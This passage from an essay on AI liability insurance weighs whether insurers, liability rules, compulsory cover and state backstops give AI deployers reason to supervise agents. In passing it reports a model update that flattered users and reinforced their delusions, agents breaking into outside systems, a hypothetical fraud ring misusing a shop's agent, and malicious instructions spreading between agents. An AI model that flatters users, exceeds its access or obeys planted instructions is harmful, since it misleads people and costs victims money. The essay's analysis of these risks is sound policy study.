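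Terrorism insurance changed even more sharply. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers typically included terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra cost, much as many now include AI agents. Earlier attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars had changed little. After insurers lost $32.5 billion in 2001, they excluded terrorism or charged far more for it, and the premium per dollar of cover at Chicago's O'Hare airport rose more than 275-fold. The increase shows how strongly insurers can react to a disaster, but an airport can do little to prevent attacks in other cities.

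### Prevention or better customers

The loss ratios of the best and worst cyber insurers were 53 percentage points apart in 2019 and 74 points apart in 2020. The best insurers may have made their customers safer, or they may have chosen customers who were already safer.

An invented example shows why loss ratios can't settle this. Two insurers cover 500 companies each, and every company pays a $100,000 premium. The strict insurer covers only companies with MFA, which each have a 2% chance a year of a $1 million ransomware loss. The lenient insurer covers only companies without MFA, which each have an 8% chance of the same loss.

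| | The strict insurer picks companies that already have MFA | The strict insurer gets companies to install MFA |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with MFA beforehand | 500 | 0 |
| Companies with MFA afterwards | 500 | 500 |
| Strict insurer's loss ratio | 20% | 20% |
| Lenient insurer's loss ratio | 80% | 80% |
| Expected losses per year beforehand | 50 | 80 |
| Expected losses per year afterwards | 50 | 50 |

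The gap is 60 points in both columns, but the strict insurer prevents 30 losses a year in one and none in the other. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would need to know which companies had MFA before they applied and what happened to those the strict insurer turned away. The study of monitored drivers separated the two effects. Comparable evidence for cyber insurance would be much more useful than loss ratios.

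Price and luck also affect loss ratios. An insurer that charges twice as much for the same customers has half the loss ratio, and a single claim can give a small insurer a very high loss ratio for the year. The gap may have widened in 2020 simply because ransomware hit some insurers' customers harder than others.

### How lawyers hide the lessons of a breach

An insurer can learn which precautions work only if someone records what went wrong. After a cyberattack, companies increasingly call a lawyer first, according to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2022) in *Do the Legal Rules Governing the Confidentiality of Cyber Incident Response Undermine Cybersecurity?* The lawyer, often called a breach coach, then coordinates the response. Dark Reading reported that nearly half of companies have lawyers lead the investigation.

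Lawyers take charge of the investigation partly to keep its findings out of court. If the investigators work for the lawyer, their findings may qualify for attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client, or work-product immunity, which protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods add in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that lawyers limit and shape what staff and investigators write down, so a plaintiff may find little even if neither protection applies.

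*Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 69 experts, describes lawyers restricting access to whatever documents exist. Insurers contribute to this by steering work to a few investigation firms and by providing lawyers who, Trout concedes, sometimes stop investigators from sharing findings even with the company that was attacked. Schwarcz and Wolff add that insurers may avoid collecting detailed records because plaintiffs could obtain them.

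The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose a shop manager turns off approval for refunds, and a fraud ring then uses the shop's agent to steal $2 million and customers' bank details. The customers may sue, so the shop's lawyer would prefer no written record of who turned approval off. The insurer might then pay the claim without learning that the lack of approval had been the problem.

Trout and colleagues expect AI incident data to be less sensitive than cyber data, because figures such as how often an agent invents facts can't help attackers or identify customers. That would remove one obstacle to sharing, but the figures could still help a plaintiff prove negligence. Schwarcz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it wasn't entirely clear how much lawyers' concern for privilege changes investigations.

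### The sceptics' argument and the reply

In 2022, law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, to whom Trout responds, made the general version of the sceptics' argument. They accept that insurers fight moral hazard, but think this only limits the carelessness that insurance itself causes. An insurer that undoes half of that carelessness still leaves people less careful than they would be without insurance.

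They also doubt that insurers can do much better, partly because of competition. For example, an insurer might spend $10,000 helping a shop limit what its agent can do, which cuts the shop's expected losses by $20,000 a year. At the next renewal, a rival can offer a price based on the lower risk without having to recover the $10,000, so the first insurer's spending helps its competitors.

Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurance to repeat the history of cyber insurance. They think AI systems are, if anything, harder to assess than ordinary computer systems, so insurers will again set prices by a customer's size and industry. They want governments to require tests and incident reports now. The United States did not pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting.

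Trout replies that insurance can make people more careful when they otherwise have too little reason to be. Fire resistance in one house also protects the neighbours, so homeowners tend to spend too little on it, while an insurer that covers the whole street gains from every fire it prevents. Trout also argues that cyber insurers have begun to solve their information problem through continuous scanning, and that AI insurers can go further because test attacks on live AI systems are cheap. Even crudely set premiums rise with the size of a business, which discourages excessive activity.

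This last point doesn't help much with autonomy, since charging by volume gives a shop no reason to supervise its agent. The spread of MFA is better evidence for Trout, though it took heavy losses to bring about, and companies frightened by ransomware had their own reasons to adopt it.

Trout admits that for liability insurers "sometimes lawyers are a safer investment than investments in safety" and wants disclosure laws to prevent this. Sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses. The two sides still disagree, mostly about whether ordinary, competing insurers will reduce losses without being forced.

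### Where the effect lasted

Insurers had the most durable effect where they shared data, could easily check that a precaution was in place, and faced little risk of competitors undercutting them.

| Risk | Shared data | What an insurer could check | Could a lenient competitor undercut it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | Pooled claims files | Use of recommended practices | Probably, but safer practice also cut claims |
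| Electrical goods | A joint laboratory | A mark on the product | Not once the law required the mark |
| Car design | Joint research and crash ratings | A published rating | Yes, but car buyers also used the ratings |
| Nuclear power | Pooled incident reports | The plant, by inspection | Not for compulsory cover |
| Cyber before 2020 | Very little | Answers to a questionnaire | Yes |
| Cyber since 2021 | Some | MFA and the results of scans | Yes, and prices fell, but the MFA requirement remained |

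Cyber insurers were slow to share data. The first policies date back decades, but major insurers only formed CyberAcuView, which analyses their combined data, in 2021. Trout and colleagues note that insurers don't always pool loss data, although US competition law allows it.

Agent data would also go out of date much sooner than anaesthesia claims, which stay useful because human bodies don't change. But insurers could see results faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that the cycle of development, use and learning takes about eight months for agents, compared with ten years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. Insurers would benefit from that speed only if they pooled their records within months.

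The size of the policy also matters. Trout reports that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above roughly $100 million, twice the highest limit Munich Re offers for AI errors. Similarly, in research on pollution insurance, cover for catastrophes such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have made companies safer, but cover for small, frequent pollution sometimes made them less careful. An insurer would therefore probably take more care over an agent that moves millions of dollars at a time than over one that issues $40 refunds.

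Insurers' earlier successes also made activities safer without reducing them. Americans kept driving, and nuclear plants produced more energy. The precautions that lasted mostly took little money or time to maintain. A hospital buys a monitor once, and MFA takes an employee a few seconds per login. By contrast, having a person approve an agent's payments costs a shop money on every refund and is harder for an insurer to check.

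A cap on refunds is much more like MFA because it costs little, software enforces it, and an insurer can verify it remotely. If agent insurance develops like the older lines, caps and restricted permissions are more likely to become lasting practices than having clerks approve each payment, except where single payments are large enough to justify a person's time.

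## Rare and severe losses

An insurer is likely to take more care over an agent that could cost it more, but only up to the policy's limit, because it doesn't pay for damage beyond that. Once a loss exceeds everything the deployer owns, further damage costs the deployer nothing either. Insurers also have no claims to learn from when losses are very rare.

A hypothetical payments company lets an agent move money between banks without approval. Each year there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the agent causes $5 billion of losses to other businesses, so the expected harm is $500,000 a year. For $100,000 a year, staff could approve the largest transfers, which would halve the chance. Approval is worth the cost because it would prevent $250,000 of expected harm a year. The company has $300 million in assets and an insurance policy with a $50 million limit.

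### Too few losses to learn from

An insurer that covered 1,000 such companies would see a loss like this about once a decade. After three years without one, it could say with 95% confidence only that each company's yearly chance of a loss was below 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the real figure. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10,000 would take 30 years without a loss, and the agents would have changed many times by then. The insurer could never learn from claims whether approval halves the chance.

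Leung and colleagues judge whether a risk is insurable using six criteria adapted from Berliner's 1982 list. Among other things, losses must happen by chance, the largest possible loss must be limited, and the premium must be acceptable to both buyer and insurer. If a type of loss has never happened, its maximum size and a fair premium are hard to estimate.

Insurers can price a risk without past claims. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects them to model the causes of an AI catastrophe and inspect developers, as nuclear insurers do with power plants. Nuclear insurers estimated the chance of a reactor accident better than the US government did, though they had the advantage of knowing roughly which failures lead to a meltdown. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also favours the nuclear comparison, but concedes that the sources and likelihood of catastrophic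 AI risks can seem unclear compared with those of nuclear risks.

Capital rules give insurers little reason to study losses this rare. The rules typically require an insurer to hold enough money to survive a 1-in-200-year loss, according to Trout and colleagues. A single 1-in-10,000-year risk hardly affects that sum, although 50 separate ones would together amount to a 1-in-200-year risk.

Insurers tend to charge extra when they are unsure of a risk, as Trout notes in his nuclear paper. This surcharge could discourage companies from using powerful agents at all. It encourages supervision only if the insurer believes human approval makes the risk smaller or easier to judge.

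### The insurer's stake stops at the limit

If the payments company's agent causes the $5 billion loss, the insurer pays $50 million. Its expected cost is therefore $5,000 a year, so the premium reflects 1% of the expected harm. Approval would save the insurer $2,500 a year. At a 60% loss ratio, it could offer the company a discount of about $4,200, but approval would cost the company $100,000.

The limit also weakens the effect of a public failure on the insurer. Suppose the insurer reads about agents breaking into outside systems, as happened in July 2026, and decides the $5 billion loss is ten times as likely as it had thought. The expected harm rises by $4.5 million a year, but the insurer's expected cost rises by only $45,000. Approval would now prevent $2.5 million of expected harm a year, of which the insurer would gain $25,000.

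Higher limits would help by raising insurers' share of a severe loss in proportion. Trout and colleagues estimate that current limits for AI cover are in the tens of millions of dollars, and think that large companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. With $1 billion of cover, insurers would bear 20% of the loss in the example. But they would probably split that amount, and an insurer with a small part of it has less reason to send an engineer to examine the agent.

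### The deployer's stake stops at its assets

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, examined how people behave when they can't pay everything they might owe. Someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 liability like a $30,000 one. By the same logic, an electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on its safety.

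Shavell's later paper on compulsory insurance puts this in a formula. A company that spends *x* on care has a chance *p(x)* of causing harm *h*. Society does best when *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. But a company whose assets *y* are less than *h* minimises *x + p(x)y*, so it spends too little on care.

The payments company would lose everything it owns, which is $300 million, or $30,000 a year on average.

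| Who bears the loss | Share of the $5 billion | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer | $50 million | $5,000 |
| The company | $300 million | $30,000 |
| The victims, or the state if it helps them | $4.65 billion | $465,000 |

Approval would save the insurer and the company $17,500 a year together, so even if they cooperated perfectly they wouldn't pay $100,000 for it. The victims would gain $232,500, but they have no say in how the company runs its agent. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* makes the same point about an AI developer that kills a million people. Once the damages exceed its assets and insurance, the developer has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm could get.

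Under strict liability, requiring approval only halves the company's expected payments, so without insurance it would need $2 billion in assets before approval paid for itself. Under a negligence rule that treats approval as sufficient care, approval removes the liability altogether, so $1 billion would be enough. Shavell concludes that the problem is less pronounced under negligence.

This is awkward for Trout and for Gabriel Weil, a law professor, because both want strict liability for dangerous AI. Trout favors it because it leaves fewer arguments about fault, which makes the law more predictable. Courts would also struggle to define sufficient care for a new technology.

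A company in this position has little reason to buy enough insurance. Insuring the full $5 billion would cost at least $500,000 a year, and 94% of that would cover damages the company could not have paid itself. In Shavell's model, a cautious company buys no cover for such a risk if it has few assets, and a company that cares only about average outcomes buys none if its assets are smaller than the possible loss. Most businesses therefore have reason to choose a limit that suits their ordinary losses.

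Trout's article on regulation by insurance gives other reasons why AI developers may neglect catastrophes. They are racing for market share, their founders tend to be overconfident, and they may expect the government to rescue them.

### One fault and many claims

Suppose one insurer covers 1,000 firms whose agents run on the same model. Each firm pays $50,000 a year for a policy with a $10 million limit, so the insurer collects $50 million a year. If a fault in the model causes a $10 million loss at each of 200 firms, the insurer owes $2 billion, or forty years of premium.

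The premium might still look adequate. Suppose the fault strikes in one year out of 100, and in an ordinary year each firm has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million loss. Expected claims are then about $30,000 per policy, a loss ratio of 60%.

Insurers normally cope with uncertainty by selling more policies, because good and bad luck average out. Xu and colleagues show why this fails when a model update can affect every customer. They let *q* be the yearly chance of a shared fault. As the number of policies grows, the variance of the average claim approaches:

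*q*(1 − *q*) × (average claim in a fault year − average claim in an ordinary year)²

Variance measures how far results spread from their average. Its square root, the standard deviation, is in dollars. The formula doesn't include the number of policies, so adding policies can't reduce the variance below this level. In the example, the average claim is $2 million in a fault year and $10,000 in an ordinary year, which gives a standard deviation of about $198,000 per policy.

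| Number of policies | Standard deviation of the average claim, no shared fault | With a shared fault that hits one firm in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10,000 | $199,000 |
| 10,000 | $3,200 | $198,000 |
| 100,000 | $1,000 | $198,000 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that insurers need limits, reinsurance, exclusions or a public backstop in addition to accurate pricing. The insurer in the example needs about $2 billion in reserve to survive the fault year. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting that money at risk, the insurer must pay them $160 million a year, more than three times the premiums.

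Insurers therefore have good reason to exclude failures of the underlying model, but the exclusion also removes an incentive to limit agents. Suppose every firm capped its agent's payments, and the caps halved the losses in a fault year. An insurer that covered shared faults would need $1 billion less in reserve and would save $80 million a year, or $80,000 per policy. That is more than the whole premium, so the insurer would have a strong reason to insist on caps. An insurer that excluded shared faults would benefit from caps only through lower ordinary losses.

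### How concentrated the risk is

The example is plausible. Trout and colleagues identify Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the providers behind over 80% of deployments. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. In 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model to be more agreeable, then withdrew the update a week later because it flattered users and reinforced their delusions. Every business that uses a model receives such a change at about the same time.

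Some features of the market reduce the danger. Each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and Trout and colleagues report that most AI application developers keep a backup from another provider. Companies also rebuild much of the technology every few months, so a hidden flaw has less time to spread than asbestos did.

Backups help when a model goes offline, but the shop has to notice a fault before it can switch. Backups also don't protect against weaknesses that all models share. Researchers have shown that malicious instructions can spread from one agent to another, though nobody has yet caused a major loss this way. Agents could also trigger harmful reactions in one another, as trading programs have done in stock market crashes. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide study such failures full-time.

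One court ruling can have a similar effect if it makes thousands of deployers liable for something they thought was safe. US liability insurance nearly collapsed in the 1980s, partly because of legal changes that insurers hadn't foreseen.

Trout and colleagues think catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers, but that insurers could still pay. They consider risks above roughly $50 billion close to uninsurable without the state. The payments company's $5 billion loss is well below that level, yet insurance did almost nothing to make approval worthwhile. The incentive insurance gives for approval therefore disappears at losses much smaller than insurers can pay.

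### Harms with nobody to claim

Some harms never become claims because nobody can sue. Trout and colleagues consider diffuse harms to society uninsurable for this reason. Suppose the agents of thousands of shops exaggerate what their products can do, and 50 million customers lose $4 each, or $200 million in total. Few people would sue over $4. Lawyers can combine small claims into one lawsuit, but they would have to show what each shop's agent said. Insurers might never pay anything, in which case the shops' premiums would stay the same.

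Victims may also be unable to show who caused their loss. If a terrorist used an AI agent to help design a disease, investigators might never learn which company's model he used. Even if they did, the company couldn't pay for the losses from a pandemic. Trout and colleagues put the direct health-related losses from COVID-19 in the United States alone at more than $10 trillion.

The extreme case is human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue or pay. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes so large that compensation would be infeasible. If he is right, ordinary insurance premiums can reflect only a minority of the expected harm, even if insurers price everything else perfectly.

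### When insurers withdraw suddenly

A disaster could also make insurers overreact, as they did when they cut back terrorism coverage after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Bank loans often required insurance, and many borrowers could no longer comply. As a result, airlines grounded aircraft and developers stopped major construction projects.

Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including lost economic output. Lost lives and property account for $56 billion of that. They attribute most of the cost to fear, which changed consumer behavior, and say the withdrawal of insurance made things worse, but they don't separate the two effects.

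They fear something similar with AI. In their worst case, a disaster causing around $100 billion in direct damage could cost the US economy several trillion dollars over five years, as insurers withdrew cover, businesses stopped adopting AI and investors pulled out. The scenario is more a warning than a forecast. It relies on studies of cyber catastrophes, and the lead author's company sells AI insurance.

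A sudden withdrawal of cover would restrain agents more than any premium, because many companies won't deploy a system they can't insure. But like a blanket exclusion, it would give careful companies no advantage over careless ones. The restraint might also be temporary. After 2001, the US government agreed to share insurers' losses from future terrorist attacks through the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, and insurers began selling terrorism cover again.

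Silent coverage makes insurers more likely to rush to withdraw, because they may discover after a disaster that they have been covering agents without charging for it. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to at least exclude AI catastrophes now, so that businesses can prepare. They also want insurers to model such catastrophes before one happens. The federal office that runs the terrorism program already asks insurers to model one attack scenario a year, and it could choose one that involves AI.

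### A mutual owned by AI developers

Despite these obstacles, Trout is hopeful that insurers can help prevent catastrophes. In his article on regulation by insurance, he argues that insurers have the most room to reduce harm where companies have the least reason to prevent it themselves. The risk of losing customers gives a company a reason to fix a faulty product, but the victims of a catastrophe may never have been customers. He thinks the best arrangement would be one specialist insurer that covers a few large AI developers for the catastrophes other policies exclude, but he doubts this will happen unless the law requires it.

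Ideally, he would make this insurer a mutual, owned by its policyholders like the nuclear operators' insurer. Trout's 2024 nuclear paper reports that the operators' inspection body once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed. After its safety warnings to the company failed, it took them to the board and the federal regulator.

Members of a mutual insurer pay for each other's accidents, so they have reason to inspect each other and share the cost of safety research. Trout and colleagues add that one AI disaster would damage every developer's reputation, much as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the nuclear industry's.

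A mutual of AI developers would face three difficulties that the nuclear mutual handles more easily. First, it would have very few members. If ten developers split a $50 billion loss equally, each would owe $5 billion, and a weakness shared by all their models could cause losses for all of them at once. Second, developers compete for customers and would be reluctant to let rivals examine their models. Third, the mutual would have no direct control over deployers. It could charge developers more if their customers let agents act alone, or require safer default settings, but it would need to know how customers use the models.

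### Catastrophe bonds

An insurer can pass some of its risk to investors by selling them catastrophe bonds. The investors put up all the money in advance and receive unusually high interest. If a specified disaster happens, the insurer keeps some or all of their money to pay claims. Investors worldwide have far more money than insurers, so these bonds could increase the cover available.

Bond prices are unlikely to show how probable investors think a very rare AI catastrophe is, though some supporters also hope they would. Suppose investors want an extra 2% a year, or $20 million, on a $1 billion bond for taking a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of losing it all. Their expected loss is only $100,000 a year. If the risk became ten times as likely, the expected loss would rise by $900,000, less than 5% of the extra interest. Changes in investors' general mood could easily hide a change that small.

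Trout and colleagues are also sceptical of these bonds. Investors know much less than AI developers about how dangerous a model is, and someone still has to assess the risk before selling the bond. The bonds are expensive because investors must put up all the money in advance. They make up only about 0.5% of cyber cover.

### Compulsory cover

A law could require companies to insure against large losses, which would at least put more money at stake. In Shavell's example, a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If he must buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a $5,000 premium, so he has more reason to avoid the activity if it is worth less than that to him.

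As with the startup in the refund example, the insured person takes more care only if the insurer can see that care. Otherwise he has even less at stake than before he bought insurance, partly because the premium has used up some of his assets. Shavell also notes that some people can't afford the premium even though their activity does more good than harm, so the best requirement may be well below the full harm.

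The payments company would need about $1.7 billion of cover, 34 times its current limit, before staff approval of transfers paid for itself. This assumes that the insurer charges exactly the expected loss and can see whether staff approve transfers.

Trout's 2024 nuclear paper proposes a stricter scheme for developers of the most advanced models. For events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have, the developer would be strictly liable up to a cap and would have to insure that liability. Compulsory insurance would also counter what Trout calls a winner's curse, in which the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. A developer that underestimated the risks would still pay a premium based on someone else's estimate of them.

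He argues that a cap much above $200 billion would only make developers do less, without making them more careful. This is an objection if the aim is to encourage AI, but someone who wants developers to hold back might see it as an advantage.

The liability would also be exclusive, so victims could sue only the developer. This makes the risk easier to insure, because one company's insurer handles the whole claim. But it protects a deployer that turned off human approval, unless the developer can recover the money from that deployer. Trout and colleagues note that exclusive liability usually allows the developer to seek this recovery. A developer that expected to pay for its customers' carelessness might therefore put limits on autonomy into its contracts.

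In his later article, Trout proposes barring developers from meeting the requirement through an insurer they own alone. A company that insures itself in this way pays its own losses, and no outsider has a reason to check its work.

Such proposals were still under discussion in 2026. In July, Trout and colleagues described special liability rules and state-backed cover for AI as ideas worth exploring. Weil has proposed compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to a Harvard College (2026) notice for a talk he gave in February.

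### The state as insurer of last resort

Some losses are so large that only a government can cover them. The best-known example of government backing is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers accidents at US nuclear plants. Private insurers pay roughly the first $500 million, the nuclear industry jointly pays about the next $13 billion, and the government is the backstop for larger losses.

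Suppose ten AI developers had the same arrangement and shared the industry's layer equally. After a $5 billion accident, insurers would pay $500 million and each developer would pay $450 million. The developer that caused the accident would pay only 9% of the cost, but each competitor would pay the same amount, so all ten would have reason to watch each other.

Governments usually help after a disaster whether or not they promised to. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments might as well agree on terms in advance and charge for the protection. Trout and colleagues report that Price-Anderson has earned the US government a modest amount. They call the terrorism program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has made insured companies less careful.

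A badly designed charge gives companies little reason to be careful, even if it raises money. Trout explains that the US government set nuclear operators' fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed number. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) warns that governments and companies may also argue over what counts as an AI incident and how much cover different incidents need. For example, if a bank's AI agent sells shares because of a false news report written by a person, it isn't obvious whether AI caused the loss.

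Trout's scheme would charge AI developers for the full expected harm of disasters. Any developer that trains a model above a certain computing threshold would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on how likely experts think various disasters are. In return, the government would cover the losses. If the experts put the chance of a $5 billion disaster at 1 in 10,000, the fee would be $500,000.

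The experts would include the developers, who have a reason to play down the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee, and paying respondents through the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. In theory, people then do best by answering honestly. The fees would help pay for safety research, with larger public contributions to projects that many developers support.

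Trout acknowledges that the survey method needs more testing and concedes that neither a government nor a company could pay after an existential catastrophe. The fee could still discourage dangerous training, because it works like a tax and doesn't depend on a later payout. But it applies to training a model, so it would affect a shop that lets its agent issue refunds without human approval only if the developer raised its prices.

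### Punitive damages for smaller accidents

Weil would use lawsuits over smaller accidents to make companies pay for the risk of larger ones. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes punitive damages, which courts sometimes award on top of compensation, for harms that companies can pay for and that are correlated with harms too large to insure. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes the aim as making AI developers and deployers expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

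In the payments example, $465,000 of the expected harm each year falls on parties with no control over the agent. Suppose the same weakness also gives the company a 1% chance each year of a $2 million accident. A court could add $46.5 million in punitive damages to the compensation for that accident, which would raise the company's expected payments by the same $465,000 a year. If approval halved both risks, it would save the company more than $230,000 a year, well over its $100,000 cost.

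If the policy covered punitive damages, the small accident would use up almost the whole $50 million limit, and the insurer would have good reason to ask who approves transfers. If the policy excluded them, the company would have to pay them itself. Either way, a small accident would cost enough to matter. Weil wants to expand punitive damages, but Trout and colleagues note that barring or limiting them makes liability easier to insure.

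In his paper on the state as insurer, Trout raises four objections to punitive damages for smaller harms that are linked to catastrophic ones. This would be a new use of punitive damages and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Such smaller harms may be hard to find. Courts would have to estimate the link to catastrophic harms and would probably do so inconsistently. Finally, the signal to companies would be so vague that they might prefer to spend money on lawyers.

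In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that a company might prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. The payments company, for example, could cap transfers for small customers, where the $2 million accidents happen, and leave the agent's access to the banks' main systems unchanged. Weil proposes that damages depend heavily on how much preventing the small harm also reduces the risk of the large one. Somebody would have to measure this, and he hopes that AI safety researchers will help.

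The proposal also depends on smaller accidents happening first. A post from the Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that liability has trouble with uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give such warnings. Trout's fee could still apply to these risks because it is based on experts' estimates and doesn't require an accident.
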